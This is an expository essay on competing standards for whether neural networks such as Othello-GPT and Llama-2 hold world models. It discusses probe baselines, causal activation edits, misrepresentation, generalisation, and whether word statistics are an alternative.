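Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could get the same result directly from the input, and "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. The second condition excludes sentiment found inside a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, since that network has to represent sentiment to do its task.

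Garg's scale resembles the first condition, in which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg limit the computations the baseline can perform. Garg instead limits the baseline's input and then looks for the best predictor under that limit.

This standard can be too strict. In the variants of Othello without flipping, a linear probe can recover the board from the raw list of moves, so by this standard no network could have a "learned" world model of them, even one that kept track of the board and used it to choose every move.

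Requiring a probe to beat a baseline can also be too lenient a test. Beating a baseline shows that the network has added information to its input, but not how that information is organised. A network that had memorised the latitude of every town separately would easily beat a baseline that sees only the spelling of the names, but it would contain a list rather than a map.

### Using the state

Many philosophers count something as a representation only if the system uses it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for activations to represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. Millière and Buckner (2024), in the second part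 of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, adopt all three and point out that standard probes provide evidence only for the first.

The argument for requiring that a network use its world model is that a world model should help explain what the network does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations have two parts. One part contains a perfect world model, but later layers read only the other part. A probe would find the world model, but the world model would not help explain the network's output.

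Harding turns use into a testable claim. If a researcher reduces the information about a property and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, the system should do worse at its task. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. Harding's solution is to try every probe that is a plausible stand-in for them, such as small linear ones, and to require that the edit make all of them less certain. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

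*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to answer *i*. A probe that is 98% sure the chest is empty has an entropy of 0.14 bits. If the edit reduces this to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers.

Millière and Buckner add that the change in behaviour should fit the hypothesis and should not be explainable as the effect of a general disturbance. Their example is a 2021 experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues on how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers pushed the activations in two opposite directions, one representing a word as inside a relative clause and the other as outside it. If BERT uses this information, one edit should increase its agreement errors and the other should reduce them, whereas a general disturbance would be unlikely to do both.

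Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's version also shows why edits are so informative. Let *z* be the activations, *f*₂ the rest of the network, and *k* a function that picks out one aspect of the output. The world model is causal if some function ψ satisfies

*k*(*f*₂(*z*)) = ψ(*g*(*z*))

In Othello, *g*(*z*) is the decoded board, *k* picks out the moves the network predicts, and ψ is the rule for legal moves. On ordinary games, the two sides of the equation could agree just because the board and the predictions both depend on the same list of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest checking the equation on activations that no input produces, such as those created by an edit.

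A network can meet this standard with very little internal structure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a network trained on Amazon reviews in which a single neuron tracks sentiment. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. By their definition, this is a causal world model of the reviewer's mood, though it consists of one number. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, does not think a network's use of a representation is enough to make it a world model.

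Van Duijn and colleagues grade evidence on three levels, which they illustrate with a standard psychology test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is out. At the behavioural level, a researcher asks the model where Maxi will look. At the representational level, the researcher uses a probe to try to decode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. At the mechanistic level, the researcher changes the encoded belief from blue to green and checks whether the model's answer changes too.

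They consider the mechanistic level the strongest. It is the strongest evidence that a network uses a particular variable, but more demanding claims may need other evidence. For example, no single edit can show that a network will perform well in unfamiliar situations, whereas behavioural tests can at least address that directly.

### Being wrong about the board

Many philosophers hold that anything that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it, as a map does when it shows a street that doesn't exist. In Millière and Buckner's example of letters thrown into a pond, the ripples don't misrepresent anything, even if someone makes a mistake and reads the wrong word from them.

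Harding includes this requirement because representations should explain failures as well as successes. Suppose BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. It might do so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect if the rest of the system uses it in the usual way and so processes the input as though the input had a property it lacks.

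An edited Othello board fits this description closely. After a researcher flips a disc in the activations, the activations misrepresent the game, and the remaining layers run as usual but predict moves for the edited board.

Othello-GPT's training offers a reply to the objection that the edited activations are wrong only because the researcher decided what they mean. Training rewarded the network for predicting moves in real games, and the edited board leads to worse predictions for this game, so the standard for error doesn't depend on the researcher. Beckmann and Queloz describe a general version of this reply by Mollo and Millière, who argue that training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selects organs, and so gives them a function that they can fail to perform.

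The edit shows that misrepresentation is possible, which is all that Harding requires. Spontaneous errors would show that it also happens without an edit, but a network can make an illegal move either because it represents the board wrongly or because it represents the board correctly and fails to use that representation. Most of the illegal moves that Balogh and Jelasity forced their well-trained chess networks to make were also illegal on the decoded board, so a mistaken representation of the board could not explain them.

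Ernest Davis proposed asking Llama-2 about distances to cities that the probe misplaces. This would also test for misrepresentation, because a wrong answer that matched the probe's error would show that the error was in Llama-2 and not just in the probe.

Yetman rejects the requirement. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who uses only the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so an incorrect representation need not lead to failure. A correct representation doesn't guarantee success either, since someone who always holds a correct map upside down will keep getting lost.

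These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. But they assume that a map can be wrong, so they don't show that something could be a map if it couldn't be wrong. Harding says only that incorrect representations typically make performance worse, which allows for exceptions like the lucky driver. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Herrmann and Levinstein, makes the narrower point that the criterion is redundant for its purpose of identifying beliefs.

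### Coherence and transfer

Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of entities in some slice of the world. His examples include a chess program's record of the board and an ant's running estimate of its position, which it uses to get home. Van Duijn and colleagues' strong sense of the term is similar, requiring one consistent model that the network uses and that generalises to new situations. Vafa and colleagues' same-state tests measure part of this consistency.

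The argument for this standard is that people want a world model to be reliable when conditions change. Marcus reports that ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game.

Transfer to new cases also helps rule out memorised answers. Yetman points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. He describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random.

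The model might have seen the real pairs in training, so Patel and Pavlick also changed every pairing while preserving the relations among the colours. The model then scored 36%. Memorised pairs could not explain this score, although the model was still wrong about two thirds of the time.

Good behaviour does not guarantee an internal model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a look-up table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly. The table would also be perfectly coherent, but they think it unhelpful to call it a model of the game. A system can therefore meet the behavioural part of this standard without meeting the weaker standards.

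Poor performance doesn't prove that a network has no world model either. A child may fail the test about Maxi's chocolate because of how the experimenter words the question, and van Duijn and colleagues warn against holding networks to standards that people would not meet. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for "local" world models, which work only for some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose networks may have only this kind.

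Marcus objects in part that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores what it knows about a given person, as one can with a database. If a world model had to look like a database, neural networks would by definition lack one. Researchers have also found and edited Othello-GPT's representations of particular squares, even though the network has no explicit table for the board. A language model working as an agent can keep an explicit map in a file, as van Duijn and colleagues note, but that world model would belong to the whole system, not to the network alone.

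### Answering new questions

The strongest standard concerns what one can find out from the model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example:

| Kind of model | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Look-up table | Only the questions whose answers it stores |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
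| Orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? |
| Simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |

Mitchell put word-embedding spaces and the results from place names at the level of maps. She suggested that a language model's record of who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery. She knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators.

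This standard is related to what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, the highest of their three kinds, which replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that covers them all. The lowest kind, conceptual understanding, connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and "the Golden Gate Bridge". The middle kind, state-of-the-world understanding, connects different things through facts about them. Beckmann and Queloz put Othello-GPT's representation of the board in this middle kind.

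A rule is useful because it lets us answer questions nobody anticipated. Mitchell's example of a 10×10 Othello board tests for this. She also asks how much work it would take to get an answer from a network's internal model.

That last question also points to a weakness in the standard. A world model has to be used to produce an answer, and a poor map-reader can get lost even with a perfect map. In a neural network, the later layers have to use the world model, so a wrong answer may come from them rather than from the model. Mitchell also thinks that people probably rely on a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb. Requiring a general simulator could therefore exclude much of what people use to find their way around.

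### Does a world model have to change?

The state of an Othello board changes with every move, but a city's latitude stays the same. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, this difference matters by definition. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to model an agent's environment and a small one to choose the agent's actions. A survey, also called *World Models* (2026), defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how this depends on the agent's actions. In symbols, it estimates

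*P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. No action changes a city's latitude, so a map of cities alone is not a world model in this sense.

Othello-GPT's board representation doesn't clearly qualify either. The network has to compute the effects of moves already played, but its task never requires it to compute the board that a possible next move would produce.

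Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition ignores the effects of actions, but it requires that a simple function can recover the environment's state from the network's activations. A network may predict the environment's future very well and still not meet this requirement, so the definition is not simply a weaker version of the one from reinforcement learning.

A good reason to prefer changing states as evidence is that a network could memorise a fixed latitude for every city it has read about, but Othello has too many positions to memorise. A model of something fixed can still be a model, though. The coordinates of 1,000 cities are only 2,000 numbers, but they determine the distances between 499,500 pairs of cities, so someone with the coordinates can work out a distance that no text has stated.

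A single latitude is therefore not a world model, because it is isolated rather than because it is static. Even a thousand latitudes and longitudes are only a look-up table if the network never combines them. A counter that goes up by one with every move does change, but it models very little of an Othello game.

Marcus's position is between the two. He says that most cognitive models are dynamic, but one of his examples is a database of people's addresses, which rarely change. The important feature of that example is that someone can update an entry. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish static understanding, such as knowing that Marie Curie was a physicist, from dynamic understanding, in which the network revises its representation while it runs.

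Researchers could test whether a map in a language model can change with new information. They could give the model a story in which Lisbon lies on the coast of Norway, check whether a probe now decodes a position further north, and ask for the distance from Lisbon to Oslo. If the decoded position and the answer both changed to match the story, the map would be more than a set of fixed labels.

### Are word statistics an alternative?

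In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark disagreed with their critic Marcus about whether Llama-2 had learned word statistics or a world model. Both sides treated these as alternatives, but whether they are depends on what "statistics" means.

Yetman finds two meanings in Bender and colleagues' description of language models as stochastic parrots. On the first, a model's task is to produce words according to patterns in its training text, which is true whatever method it uses. On the second, its method is to retrieve memorised combinations, and only this conflicts with having a world model. Millière and Buckner call it a "Re-description Fallacy" to think that describing a model's task as next-token prediction settles how the model works.

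Even simple statistics can contain a model of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give two examples. One is word co-occurrence, which contains a rough linear model of geography and social relations. The other is a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change according to a fixed rule. If *n* numbers describe the system's full state, then 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct that state, up to a smooth distortion. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so five successive readings of the angle are generally enough. If a network received those readings and turned out to represent the speed, it would have done less than it seemed, because the readings already contain the information about speed.

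They conclude that more work is needed to show that the map found by Gurnee and Tegmark is "learned". But their condition compares the activations with the network's input, and Llama-2's input is a name, not a table of word counts. The network had to extract those counts from its training text. Taken literally, the condition therefore requires a baseline like Garg's spelling floor, and a map built entirely from word pairs could meet it.

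The weakest standard requires only that a probe can decode some structure of the world from a model's representations. Static word vectors meet it, since a probe can decode a rough map from them, and they are built from statistics about which words appear together. By this standard, a model can learn such statistics and have a world model at the same time. Anyone who finds this too generous is objecting to the standard.

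A set of static word vectors doesn't meet a standard that requires the map to be used, because nothing in the set uses it. A language model might use what it learned from the same statistics in different ways. It could treat strongly associated places as close together, or it could work out distances from positions. These methods would give different results where association and distance don't match. For example, texts probably mention New York together with London far more often than with Scranton, Pennsylvania, which is only about 160 kilometres from New York.
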